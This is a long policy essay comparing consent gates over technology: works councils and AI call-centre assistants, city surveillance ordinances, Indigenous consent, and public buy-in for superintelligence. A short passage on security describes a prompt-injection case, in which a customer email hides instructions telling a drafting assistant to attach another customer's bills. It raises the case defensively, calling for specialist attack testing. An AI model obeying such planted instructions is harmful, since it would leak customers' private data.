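Still, the experiment shows that a vendor's first design need not be the only productive one. The call centre could test this properly by alternating weekly for two months between a version of the assistant with the vendor's defaults and one with the council's changes, and counting solved problems, repeat calls and sick days under each. If each version ran for a month straight, a busy month could make either one look bad.

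Milanez calls for repetitions with more participants, in other sectors and in other countries. Firms that let researchers bring managers and works councils together over a new system may already be more cooperative than most. The experiment tested consultation, but German participants know that a council can withhold consent to many real systems. Repeating it in a country where management can ignore the workers' suggestions would help separate the value of consultation from the value of being able to refuse.

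### Older research on productivity and technology

Economists argued about works councils long before AI, and their research gives little support to either side's strongest claims. IZA World of Labor's *Do works councils raise or lower firm productivity?*, a review of mainly German studies, concluded that councils can raise productivity, but that the average effect had shrunk over 20 years. The benefits included better information and more investment in skills specific to the firm. The drawbacks included paying council members released from their ordinary work, slower decisions and less investment in physical capital.

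The review found a positive effect more likely where a firm also takes part in collective bargaining, where management and the council have no conflict of interest, and where co-determination rests more on voluntary agreements than on legal requirements. The last condition seems to count against compulsory consent. However, firms with good relations reach voluntary agreements more easily, so the relations may explain the productivity. Management may also agree voluntarily because it knows what the council could enforce.

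Jirjahn, Laible and Mohrenweiser used survey data from 2014 and 2015 to study management practices, such as performance targets and bonuses, in more than 1,900 German industrial plants. Whether these practices raised productivity depended partly on whether the plant had a works council, according to Böckler Impuls (2023), the Hans Böckler Foundation's newsletter. A council may therefore affect how well a system works, as well as whether management can introduce it.

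Research on digital technology before generative AI is similarly mixed. Belloc and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Genz and others in which German plants with works councils used less digital technology, except where many employees did physically demanding work. Belloc and colleagues' own earlier research found more advanced technology in European workplaces with employee representation. The German exception suggests that councils welcome machines that reduce physical strain and are warier of those that do office work. The results on robots may therefore be too optimistic a guide to office tools such as a language model that drafts emails.

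All these averages combine very different councils. Stettes (2024), in *Transformation und die Rolle von Betriebsräten*, published by the employer-linked German Economic Institute, criticises studies that implicitly assume all works councils have the same attitudes and effects. Budde, Dohmen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitbestimmung wirkt*, treat a council's composition as decisive. The group's earlier work found that blue-collar representatives put great weight on keeping existing staff. The same legal right could therefore produce opposite results in two call centres, for example if one council is mostly agents and the other mostly office staff.

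### Delay and abandoned projects

Direct evidence on AI is recent and consists mostly of surveys. In the Weizenbaum Institute's sample, where every company had a works council, the share with AI in regular use rose from 50% in 2024 to 62% in 2025. Councils with a power of consent therefore do not keep AI out of German companies. But there is no sample of similar companies without councils, so nobody can tell whether the share would otherwise have been 65% or 80%.

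The 160 companies that answered in both years provide slightly better evidence. If consent slowed AI down, we would expect use to grow least in personnel departments, where software most often assesses individuals. Use there (including pilots) rose by only one percentage point, to 17%, while in research and development it rose by 11 points, to 41%. But use in sales and marketing also rose by only one point, so the slow growth in personnel departments may not be due to consent. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suggest that the make-up of this smaller sample, with fewer large companies, may explain some of the pattern.

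In 2025, 40 of the 440 companies had given up on an AI application in IT after a pilot, 21 had done so in human resources and 15 in procurement. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack explain that in quite a few cases expectations had been too high and the benefits did not appear. They do not attribute any of these decisions to a works council's refusal. An employer that drops a disappointing tool might well blame the council, and the council might claim credit for stopping it, so a useful survey would have to ask both sides about the same project.

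Almost no one has measured how long consent takes. Krzywdzinski concedes in heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation* that consultation may occasionally slow a rollout, but he considers the time well spent. The same article reports that employees complain much less about more intense work where management involves the council from the start. The survey covered managers and council members, not ordinary employees, so the evidence on complaints is second-hand at best. A council that management treats well may also judge the software more favorably.

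Comparing adoption rates also cannot show whether councils delay purchases. If every plant with a council bought its robots six months later than it otherwise would, some purchases planned for 2018 would slip into 2019, but about as many would slip from 2014 into 2015. The number of plants that adopt between 2015 and 2018 would hardly change, so Findeisen and colleagues' result on adoption is compatible with a delay at every plant with a council.

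Employers could measure this themselves. A company with call centres in Germany, Ireland and Poland knows when it introduced the same assistant in each country, what it changed in Germany, and how many complaints it received at each site. If multinational companies published these records, readers could see how many weeks were lost and which faults were avoided. The Oxford Internet Institute plans to combine firms' administrative records with new employer surveys to study whether firms adopt AI and what kind they adopt.

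### The employers' case at its best

Employers can argue that researchers see only the projects somebody proposed. A manager who expects ten weeks of talks may never suggest a tool that would save each agent five minutes a day. A multinational may introduce a product everywhere except Germany. Neither decision leaves a dispute, a refusal or an abandoned pilot for researchers to count. Small improvements are the most likely to be lost this way, because managers have little reason to fight for them.

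This argument also casts doubt on what the high productivity of plants with both councils and robots shows. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that councils make employers take displaced workers into account, so that only the more profitable projects go ahead. Suppose four plants of equal size each plan a project, and the projects would raise output by 2%, 4%, 10% and 12%. If the councils' demands stop the two smallest, the average gain of the remaining projects rises from 7% to 11%, but the total gain falls by more than a fifth.

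The loss may be worth accepting. Economists call technology that displaces many people and saves little money "so-so automation", and a project that raises output by 2% but puts 50 people out of work may leave society worse off. But a council cannot easily tell such a project from a harmless one with equally small benefits. The email drafting might save only a little time and displace nobody, and the agents would lose a convenience if management decided it wasn't worth negotiating over.

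Employers also worry about being stuck with a bad agreement after the talks have ended. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), which announces Brenscheidt's toolkit, warns that a badly drafted agreement can lock a company into terms that are hard to uphold. If the call centre promises that a colleague will check every email about charges, and a later model makes almost no mistakes in them, management may keep paying for a check that no longer helps anyone. The association still advises employers to involve councils early, because councils that help introduce AI report higher acceptance and smoother workflows.

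A rough calculation shows which facts would decide the matter. Requiring consent is worthwhile in money terms if

p × q × H > C

where p is the share of systems that would do serious harm, q is the chance that the council prevents it, H is the cost of the harm and C is the average cost of obtaining consent. In the earlier example, a dispute that went to the conciliation board cost management about €129,000. Suppose that a harmful system costs agents and customers €600,000 and that the council prevents half of such harm. If every system ended up before the board, consent would pay only if more than 43% of systems were harmful. If one in ten did, and the other nine cost €10,000 each in negotiations, the average cost would be €21,900 and the threshold about 7%.

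The figures for harm and negotiating costs are invented, and the formula gives equal weight to a euro lost by an agent and a euro lost by the company. It also leaves out the improvements that negotiation brings to systems that were not harmful. But it explains why employers and unions can disagree while both describing their experience honestly, since an employer remembers the system that went to the board and the council remembers the nine that didn't. Nobody has good figures for p or q, and the cost depends largely on how many routine cases the two sides can settle through a framework agreement.

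### Which harms a works council can catch

The next table sets out the evidence on seven kinds of harm. "Measured" means researchers compared groups or designs, "documented in cases" means the effect appears in particular workplaces, and "only argued" means the effect is plausible but supported by reasoning alone. Cases show that an effect can occur, but not how often it does. For example, *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues) covers cases from five parts of the world, but it is unlikely to include workplaces where nobody negotiated.

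| Harm | What a German works council can do | Evidence that this reduces the harm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert monitoring | Withhold consent and restrict storage and access | Representatives at contact centres in Germany and Norway won limits | Documented in cases |
| Unfair assessment | Keep scores out of appraisals and demand tests | Agreements contain such rules, but nobody has counted the unfair ratings they prevented | Only argued |
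| Work pressure | Negotiate targets, breaks and time for checks | Job quality improved in the OECD's simulation | Measured, but only in a simulation |
| Job loss | Negotiate a social plan and use its other rights as leverage | Workers were about 4 points more likely to stay when robots arrived | Measured for robots, not for AI |
| Errors that hurt customers | Pass on what staff know, with no general right to refuse | Agents can often foresee mistakes | Only argued |
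| Security flaws | Ask questions, usually without the skills to test the answers | A delay may give specialists time to test | Only argued |
| Misuse by outsiders | Very little | Staff may notice suspicious requests | Only argued |

Works councils have the most legal power over monitoring, but the evidence of their effect there is weaker than supporters suggest. Böckler Impuls (2026) says that works councils prevent the total surveillance of employees by algorithms, and individual agreements do forbid it. But the large European survey found more monitoring where employees had representatives, so it is defensible to claim that councils can limit how management uses monitoring, but not that they generally prevent it.

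It is easier to document a rule against unfair assessment than to show that the rule works. If management agrees to ignore the call scores, supervisors go back to judging agents themselves, and they may be no fairer to someone with a regional accent. The council would have to compare ratings from before and after the agreement to know whether it helped. In an OECD survey, nearly two thirds of managers who used software to manage staff had concerns about its effect on workers, most often because it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

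Work pressure is hard to control because it often comes from how software distributes tasks rather than from any single setting. The INCODING project studied an industrial company and a delivery service in Germany. At the industrial company, the software rearranged the sequence of orders without making the work more intense. At the delivery service, it matched drivers to orders and did affect intensity. The works council there also claimed that management informally used the data to discipline drivers, which management strongly denied. Neither company's works council was able to analyse and shape the technology itself. Experiments and surveys find better conditions where workers have a say, and Cazes reports for the OECD that companies that adopt AI and have some form of worker representation offer significantly better working conditions. But that comparison is descriptive, and good employers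 may be more willing to accept representatives.

Job loss is the best-measured harm in the table even though the council cannot veto it. This supports the view that a council's rights work together, since management may keep people on partly because it needs the council's agreement on something else. The data on robots do not show whether this is hold-up, as employers call it, or bargaining, as unions call it.

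The gate is weakest against harms that come from outside the workplace. For example, a customer's email could contain hidden instructions for the drafting assistant to attach another customer's bills. The nine have no particular skill at finding such a flaw, and an agent in a hurry may not notice the attachment. Whether or not the council has agreed to the system, the company needs a specialist to test it by simulating attacks before criminals attempt them.

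A consent requirement can also hinder security. Many German companies use AI to watch their networks for intruders, and because this software usually records what employees do, it needs the works council's agreement. The draft agreement for the call centre requires the assistant's logs to be deleted after 90 days. That protects agents from a supervisor looking for old mistakes, but if somebody discovers a break-in four months after it happened, the logs that could explain it will be gone. The two sides could keep an encrypted copy for a year that a security specialist can open only together with a council member.

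## Gates held by residents and Indigenous peoples

An employer's payroll shows who can vote for a works council, but nobody has a list of the people who drive past a police camera. Some American cities nevertheless require a public review and a council vote before city departments use surveillance technology. Under international law, governments should also seek the consent of Indigenous peoples before approving projects on their land.

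### How a city approves surveillance technology

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors to report traffic and free parking spaces. The lights also contained cameras. The police took well over a year to realise this, and in 2018 they began using the footage to solve crimes. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper article reposted by PANA, a group that works with immigrants and refugees, describes how civil rights advocates and technology experts worked together against the cameras. The system was switched off in 2020, and two years later the council passed a surveillance law, the TRUST Ordinance. A campaigner quoted in Gizmodo's *San Diego Citizens Wrest Control of Surveillance Tech* said San Diego was only the second American city, after Oakland, to include a civilian oversight board in such a law.

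San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) sets out the current procedure. A department that wants a new technology must hold a public meeting in every council district where it will use the technology. It must also write a use policy and an impact report covering the alternatives and any known failures elsewhere. The volunteer Privacy Advisory Board then has 90 days to support the proposal, ask for changes, object or take no position. If the board does nothing, the department can go straight to the council.

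The council may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the use will safeguard civil rights, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less. The department must then report every year, and the council can change or withdraw its approval. The report must list any software update that expanded or reduced what the system can do. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) tells departments to ask the vendor if they don't know about updates.

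People the city surveils in violation of these rules can sue for at least $1,000, but they must first give the city 30 days to fix the violation. They can recover at most $15,000 in lawyers' fees, which means few lawyers will want such a case.

In Oakland, too, volunteers advise the city council, which makes the decision. The city's Privacy Advisory Commission had nine seats in 2019, seven of them for the council districts, and two of the nine were vacant (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission minutes, 2019). The volunteers in both cities have only a right to be consulted, so if residents hold a consent gate at all, it is the council's vote.

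### San Diego's licence plate readers

San Diego's police later proposed new streetlight cameras, this time with Flock Safety software that reads licence plates and builds a searchable database of every vehicle in view. In June 2023 the board advised the council to reject the plan, as OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023) reports. The council approved the plan that year by six votes to three, and the police installed 500 cameras.

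The first yearly review came in late 2025. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) advised the council to approve the license plate readers "contingent on" several changes. Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025) described the same advice as a recommendation to stop unless the police adopted dozens of new rules. Both readings are fair, and that is a problem because a council that wants the cameras can treat conditional advice as approval. The police agreed to accept or consider most of the recommendations, and their chief said they had expanded audits and tightened the rules on sharing data. The council renewed its approval five to three.

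The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board used blunter wording in April 2026, when it voted unanimously to "reject" further use until the police had fully addressed its recommendations (*Minutes of Special Meeting*, 2026). A majority of the council still voted in June to continue the contract.

The council changed its mind in November, after news broke that the police had allegedly used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), another reposted news article, reports that Raul Campillo, a council member who had supported the system, withdrew his support that day. Stephen Whitburn had done the same in October, saying that families feared immigration officers would use the data. The mayor promised not to veto a refusal. On 16 November the council voted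 7–0, with two members absent, to end use of the readers. By noon the next day, almost every officer had lost access.

San Diego's contract, worth nearly $12 million, did not allow the city to drop the plate readers and keep the ordinary streetlight cameras (Balc, 2026, *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*). The council therefore voted on the cameras too, and withdrew its approval of them by five votes to two.

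The yearly review gave the council an easy way to stop the system, and the conditions probably made the police somewhat more careful. But the council refused more than three years after the board first advised it to, and only after an alleged abuse that the safeguards had not prevented. If the board had held the power of consent, it would have blocked the readers in 2023, but it would also have overruled an elected majority and denied the police a tool that has assisted hundreds of investigations.

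Oakland's council also went ahead against advice. In October 2025 the city's commission voted 4–2 against expanding the police camera network, and two of its members soon resigned, citing a growing emphasis on mass surveillance. A council committee then failed to pass the plan, but the full council approved it in December, as Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025) reports. One council member voted against it, according to Kurrant's *Oakland approves $2.25 million contract for citywide AI-powered cameras*, and the council required the police to seek bids from other vendors during the two-year contract. The commission does not oppose every police tool, and gave another one a favourable recommendation in April 2026.

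### Whose consent a council vote expresses

The council's vote has one essential feature of consent, since elected representatives can refuse and the police then have to stop. But the council is also part of the organisation that deploys the system. It funds the police, and voters hold it responsible for crime. The call centre equivalent would be a vote by the company's directors after hearing from the works council.

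The voters differ too. Only staff elect the nine members in the call centre, whereas a city's voters include many people the cameras hardly affect and many who want them. Families who fear deportation are a minority, and some cannot vote. They could speak at public meetings, and their fear persuaded Whitburn, but they depended on his sympathy. A works council member who ignored a similar fear among the staff could lose the next election.

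San Diego's ordinance also exempts technology that the city uses to monitor and investigate its own employees. German works councils have their strongest rights over such technology, so the two kinds of gate cover largely different uses.

### What free, prior and informed consent requires

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Under Article 19, governments must consult these peoples through their own representative institutions "in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent" to laws and administrative measures that may affect them. Article 32 imposes a similar duty before a government approves any project affecting their lands or resources, such as a mine or a dam. "Free" means without pressure or manipulation, and "prior" means before the decision.

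The Declaration is not a treaty. Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), from 1989, binds the countries that have ratified it, but only about two dozen have. Its Article 6 requires consultation in good faith "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent".

Governments and Indigenous organisations disagree about what happens if a people says no. On the weaker reading, a government must sincerely try to get consent but may go ahead without it. The drafting history supports this reading, because governments softened an earlier draft of the Declaration that said states "shall obtain" consent. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States still voted against the final text, partly because they feared a veto, although all four later endorsed it. The ILO also says its convention contains no veto.

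Supporters of the stronger reading reply that asking for consent means little if the people asked cannot refuse. They point out that the Declaration uses firmer language elsewhere. Article 10 forbids relocating Indigenous peoples without their consent, and Article 29 forbids storing hazardous materials on their land without it. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Suriname had to obtain the Saramaka people's consent, not just consult them, for large projects with a major impact on their territory.

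In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, rejected a general veto but argued that the greater the impact on a people, the stronger the presumption that a project should not proceed without their consent. This resembles the Dutch rule for works councils, under which a refusal stands unless the employer can show good reason to override it. Anaya's reading is the most workable, but it depends on an independent judge, because a government that wants a mine could otherwise avoid the presumption by deciding that the impact is not serious enough.

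### A gas plant that changed its cooling system

The Squamish Nation, an Indigenous people in western Canada, gained a power of consent through a contract. Woodfibre LNG wanted to build a plant on the Nation's traditional territory to liquefy natural gas for export. Canadian law required the government to consult the Nation but gave the Nation no veto. The company nevertheless agreed to a separate environmental assessment run by the Nation.

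In 2015 the Nation set 25 conditions for the plant, its pipeline and the provincial government, and the company signed a binding agreement accepting those that applied to it. The company had planned to cool the plant with seawater from the sound, which could have harmed fish. The agreement let the Nation choose the cooling technology, and it chose air cooling.

Environmental groups had also opposed the seawater system, so the Nation may not deserve all the credit. But the agreement gave it the final say over a central part of the design, which is more authority than either city's privacy board has ever had. The project still divided the Nation, whose council only narrowly approved the financial terms in 2018.

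### A council of elders formed to consent

Philippine law goes further than the Declaration. Since 1997 a mining company has needed the consent of the Indigenous people whose ancestral land it wants to use, and a government commission certifies that they have consented. The law defines consent as a consensus the people reach under their own customs, without outside manipulation.

Mount Canatuan, on the island of Mindanao, is sacred to the Subanon people. A subsidiary of the Canadian company TVI Pacific wanted to mine gold there. Traditional leaders opposed the mine, but a new "council of elders", which the government commission recognised, signed an agreement with the company. The traditional leaders objected that under Subanon custom the new council had no authority to make agreements about the mountain. The company began production in 2004. A traditional Subanon court later found that the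 company had violated customary law, and in 2011, after about seven years of mining, the company acknowledged wrongdoing and took part in a cleansing ritual.

On paper, the company had everything the law required, including a council, a signature and a certificate. Checking for the warning signs of uninformed consent in a workplace would not have revealed the problem, because the new elders may have understood the agreement. An outsider would have had to ask when the council was formed, who chose its members and whether the people had recognised it before the company arrived.

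### Speech recordings in Māori

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has applied a similar idea to AI. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud and collected more than 300 hours of recordings, which it used to build speech recognition software. It turned down outside companies that wanted the data and wrote a licence that requires anyone who uses the recordings to benefit Māori.

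A community can protect an archive it holds by refusing to hand it over, but it has no comparable control over speech that is already online. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, some of it in Māori. The broadcaster Te Hiku Media objected that OpenAI had not sought consent from the Māori people.

### Who belongs to the group

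Unstable group boundaries, which worried Germany's Federal Labour Court in the couriers' case, are a constant difficulty for Indigenous peoples. The Declaration does not define who is Indigenous, and the ILO convention treats how a people identifies itself as a fundamental criterion. The Saramaka descend from Africans who escaped slavery, and Suriname disputed their claim partly because some members had left the territory. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights still accepted them as a people with a right to their land. It considered whether they were a distinct community and did not require every member to live the same way.

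Even a people with an undisputed membership may have more than one government. Before building the Coastal GasLink pipeline in western Canada, the developer signed agreements with the elected councils of all 20 First Nations along the route. Hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en, one of those nations, opposed the project. The elected councils exist under a Canadian statute and mainly govern reserves, while the chiefs claim authority over the much larger traditional territory. Police arrested opponents of the pipeline in 2019 and 2020, and the company finished building it in 2023.

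When a people has two governments, a developer can seek consent from the one more likely to agree. German law prevents a similar choice between local and central works councils by deciding in advance which is responsible. An outsider cannot settle the question as simply for a people with two governments. The developer could at least ask both governments how they divide their authority before making either an offer, and wait if they disagree.

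Cities avoid the problem by using the electoral roll, but this excludes some affected people. A license plate reader in San Diego also records commuters from other towns and visitors from Mexico, who can't vote for the city council.

### Representatives without pay

Members of San Diego's privacy board are unpaid, although some have expertise in law or cyber security. Their chair, Tim Blood, told Axios that they don't know what new tools the city is buying (*San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight*, 2026). A German works council would have a right to that information.

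The TRUST SD Coalition, which had campaigned for the ordinance, filled part of the gap by giving the board a packet of documents at the April meeting. Dozens of residents spoke there, nearly all against the cameras. This work is useful, but the people who came to an evening meeting are not a representative sample of the city, because residents who want the cameras or have no strong opinion had little reason to attend.

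Under Philippine rules, the company that wants a project pays for the consent process. A German employer also pays for its works council, but the council usually exists before the employer wants anything from it. The elders who signed for Mount Canatuan were not an established body before the company sought their consent, so funding alone would not have made them independent.

### A queue of 300 technologies

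San Diego's original ordinance gave the city one year to review the technologies it already used. Departments identified about 300. By July 2023 none had completed the process, and the council unanimously extended the deadline to September 2026 (Wray, 2023, *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years*). StateScoop reports a calculation from the council's debate that holding a meeting in each of nine districts for each of 300 technologies would require 2,700 meetings a year. This is a worst case, since not every tool is in use everywhere, but the problem is the same as with the call centre's updates.

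The mayor then proposed shortening the list. City officials had called the process too cumbersome. Since February 2024 the ordinance has exempted many databases, fixed security cameras that protect city property, and software the police use to analyse data from technology that is already approved or exempt. Pegah Parsi, the board's vice chair, told Courthouse News that the changes had removed a significant amount of oversight. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the city cut back the ordinance without having applied or tested it.

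Both sides have a point. Nobody could have examined 300 technologies properly in a year. But San Diego's departments had sent the board very few of them, and had no reason to hurry because they could keep using existing systems in the meantime. A German employer, by contrast, loses money while it waits for consent to new software.

In December 2025 the police acquired Flock Nova, a platform that can combine plate readings, emergency calls and other records. The city told neither the board nor the council because it considered the platform exempt as analysis software. The city attorney later told the board that the agreement was only a trial. French judges have rejected that argument when employers had in effect already deployed a system. The police say they are not using the platform. Blood did not dispute the exemption but wants the board to take part in close decisions. A blanket exemption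 for analysis software is a poor idea, because combining approved sources can reveal things that none of them reveals alone.

The board has handled the remaining queue partly by approving technologies in bulk. In April 2026 it separated the plate readers from the other 53 police technologies and accepted all 53 in a single vote, though it expected the police to address its written recommendations. It was sensible to concentrate on the plate readers, the most intrusive system, but the board cannot have discussed each of the others much that evening.

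Another 24 technologies remained, in about 11 departments. In April the city expected to finish reviewing them by September. By July it expected only to start by then, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026). The ordinance requires the city to submit at least one a month, and at that rate submitting all 24 would take two years. Under the ordinance, the board is also supposed to rank technologies by their potential impact on civil rights, but it decided that going department by department would be more efficient. The library is third in its order, and parks and recreation is last.

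Oakland shortened its list of technologies needing approval with more help from its volunteer commission, which met city staff several times to work on the changes. The Oakland City Council (2021) exempted routine record-keeping systems and no longer required departments to return repeatedly for technology that already had an approved policy. Bultman (2026) reports in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* that a bill before San Francisco's legislature in July 2026 would also have reduced oversight.

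Cities with a long list of systems to review could approve low-risk tools as a class and start the individual reviews with the most intrusive systems. They could also require departments to switch off any high-risk system whose paperwork is late, so that delays hurt the department that causes them.

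## Asking consent before a general-purpose model is released

San Diego could switch off its plate readers because the city itself had chosen to use them. The call centre's works council has similar power over the assistant, but only inside the call centre. Neither has any say over whether a developer releases the general-purpose model on which such products run. Some people therefore want developers to be required to get consent before releasing a model, or even before building it.

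### What changes when the gate moves to the developer

A general-purpose model affects a far larger group. The group includes the model's users, the people whose work it takes over, the customers who receive its emails and the victims of anyone who misuses it. For a popular model this may be everyone, and that group has no list of voters or elected body.

Nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when it is released, either. The nine council members could ask management which decisions the call scores would affect. The developer could not have answered that question when it released the underlying model, because no one had yet thought of using the model to score calls.

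People cannot opt out of some of the risks of a general-purpose model. If a criminal uses one to break into a hospital's computers, the attack harms patients even if they have never used AI, and refusing to use a chatbot would not protect them. Refusal can protect staff in a workplace, because the organisation that deploys the system usually also controls how it affects them.

A country's refusal may also apply only within its borders. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and the service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had added an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. One country's refusal can evidently win better terms, but the model remained available elsewhere during those weeks, including to anyone abroad who wanted to use it against Italians. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it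 work, people can copy them, and no country can recall the copies.

Within one country, a higher level of government can take away a lower level's power to refuse a deployment. In October 2026 the advocate Nathan Calvin criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, partly because its language seemed intended to stop American states from blocking dangerous deployments. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

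### The call for public buy-in

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The Statement calls for a ban on developing it until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". More than 70,000 people have signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and the right.

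In its announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute objects that companies are pursuing superintelligence without "broad public consent". It argues that a few companies have no right to take this risk on everyone's behalf, because a mistake could affect everyone and might be irreversible. Consent would therefore be required before development, since requiring it only before release would not stop a system that had already escaped its makers' control.

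The two conditions are separate because scientists could agree that superintelligence was controllable while most people still did not want to live with it. Public enthusiasm also would not make an uncontrollable system safe. The Statement leaves open how to measure public buy-in. A poll, a referendum and an act of parliament could give different answers, and the signatories probably disagree about which would count.

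The institute's own polling found 64% agreement with its position and 5% support for the status quo, as Mowshowitz notes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Those figures are good evidence that few people want developers to continue as they are, but they are a poor substitute for consent because respondents did not have to weigh a particular system or live with the result. Opinion can also move quickly, so a government that had measured buy-in in August 2026 might have needed to measure it again in October. Public attention surged after a researcher resigned from Anthropic that September over the risk of human extinction and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #81*.

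Opponents point out that a ban would also harm people without their consent, such as a patient waiting for a cure that a more capable system might help to find. A ban in one country might also let another take the lead in AI. The risk intelligence firm RANE warns in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) that even limits on releasing American models could slow innovation and benefit Chinese rivals. Supporters can reply that this is a reason for an international agreement, but such an agreement would need the consent of governments whose citizens may have no say.

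### Panels, experts and elections

A more modest proposal is to ask a small group of ordinary people for advice. Organisers of a citizens' panel draw members by lot so that they roughly match the population in age, sex and education. The members hear from experts who disagree with one another, discuss the matter over several days and write recommendations. Belgium convened a panel of 60 people to discuss AI in early 2024. Meta consulted about 1,500 people in four countries on chatbots in 2023.

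In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans which rules an AI model should follow. Anthropic then trained a small model on the rules they chose, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. The participants influenced the model's behaviour, but the model was only experimental, and they could not have stopped a release.

A panel's members know more about the subject than people who answer a poll, and they have nothing to gain from the launch. But whoever convenes the panel chooses the question, so a company can ask how its chatbot should behave without asking whether to release it. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont also objects to giving such panels the power to decide, because everyone else would have to defer blindly to people they did not elect. In the call centre, the agents can at least vote out the nine at the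 next election.

Ireland met Lafont's objection by having a citizens' assembly advise on abortion and then holding a referendum, which passed in 2018. The process took about a year and a half. Developers release new models far more often than that, so voters could use this procedure to set the rules models must meet, but not to decide whether to release each one.

Others would leave the decision to experts. Medicines regulators approve drugs without a public vote, and few patients would want one. Estimating whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon also takes specialist knowledge. However, experts have no special authority on how much risk is worth taking, or who should bear it. And unlike patients, who can refuse an approved drug, the people whom a weapon would kill have no way to refuse the model.

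Lay people can make sound decisions about technical risks. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted certain genetic engineering experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research with more safeguards than the federal government required, and the council made them law in 1977. A similar board reviewing the release of a general-purpose model would lack the advantages the Cambridge board had: one laboratory technique to examine, work confined to known buildings, and two institutions that could not easily leave town.

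On a fourth view, voters have already consented by electing governments, which decide how to regulate dangerous products. Nobody asks for a separate vote on each new car. This is the strongest reply to the claim that releasing a model without a referendum is illegitimate. Still, a voter chooses one candidate based on dozens of issues, and a legislature that has never debated AI has not agreed to anything on its voters' behalf. Elections also exclude foreigners. A call-centre agent in Leipzig can vote for the Bundestag but not for the US Congress, which has far more power over the companies that build the model behind the AI assistant she uses.

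### When may someone impose a risk on others?

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. If the right were absolute, nobody could drive, since driving slightly endangers pedestrians. Hansson therefore argues in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A pedestrian accepts some danger from cars because she benefits from ambulances and deliveries, and because the same traffic rules protect everybody.

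By this standard, a developer cannot justify a release just by showing that its total benefits exceed its harms. If a model saves a million people an hour each but ruins a few thousand freelance translators, the translators can fairly ask what the system does for them. The developer, or more plausibly the state, would have to share the gains with them or offer them protection.

The criterion is hard to apply, since people disagree about what a fair system is, and a government can always claim that its own is fair. Comparing total harms and benefits, as an economist might prefer, would at least give an answer, but it would let a developer expose a small group to almost any danger if enough other people each gained a little.

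Another weakness of asking individuals about their own risk is that it treats scattered deaths and human extinction alike. Suppose one model exposes each of the world's eight billion people to an independent one-in-ten-million chance of death in scattered accidents. It would kill about 800 people on average. A second model will almost certainly kill nobody but has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone. Each person's own risk is the same, so someone who considered only that would have equal reason to accept either model. Anyone who cares whether humanity survives would consider the second much worse, and only a collective decision can take account of that difference.

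Hansson himself doubts that informed consent suits such decisions. In a 2006 article on engineering and planning projects, he argued that nobody can identify the affected people accurately enough, and that giving each a veto is unrealistic. His third objection, the most useful here, is that people asked for consent can only accept or reject an option someone else has designed, when it may matter more that they take part earlier, while the options are still open. A vote on the day of release would come too late for that, like consulting the nine after management had signed the contract.

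### Who should have a say?

A familiar democratic principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and what they decide depends on who may vote. He argued that the only way to avoid the circularity is to include everyone who might be affected by any decision the voters could make, which would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

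Many readers take that conclusion as a reason to reject the principle. Robert Nozick had already argued in 1974 that being affected by a decision does not create a right to vote on it. If four men propose to the same woman, her answer deeply affects them all, but none of them has a right to vote on it. Other philosophers would give a vote only to people whom a decision binds, as a law binds a country's residents. Under that rule, foreigners would have no say in an American decision to approve a model, even though a criminal could use the model against them.

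Nozick's example works because the woman is deciding about her own life. The comparison is weaker for a developer releasing a model that could help criminals, because the developer is deciding about other people's safety. But Goodin's conclusion does not require a worldwide vote on every model. He suggested that people who are affected but have no vote might at least have a claim to compensation, which is easier to arrange.

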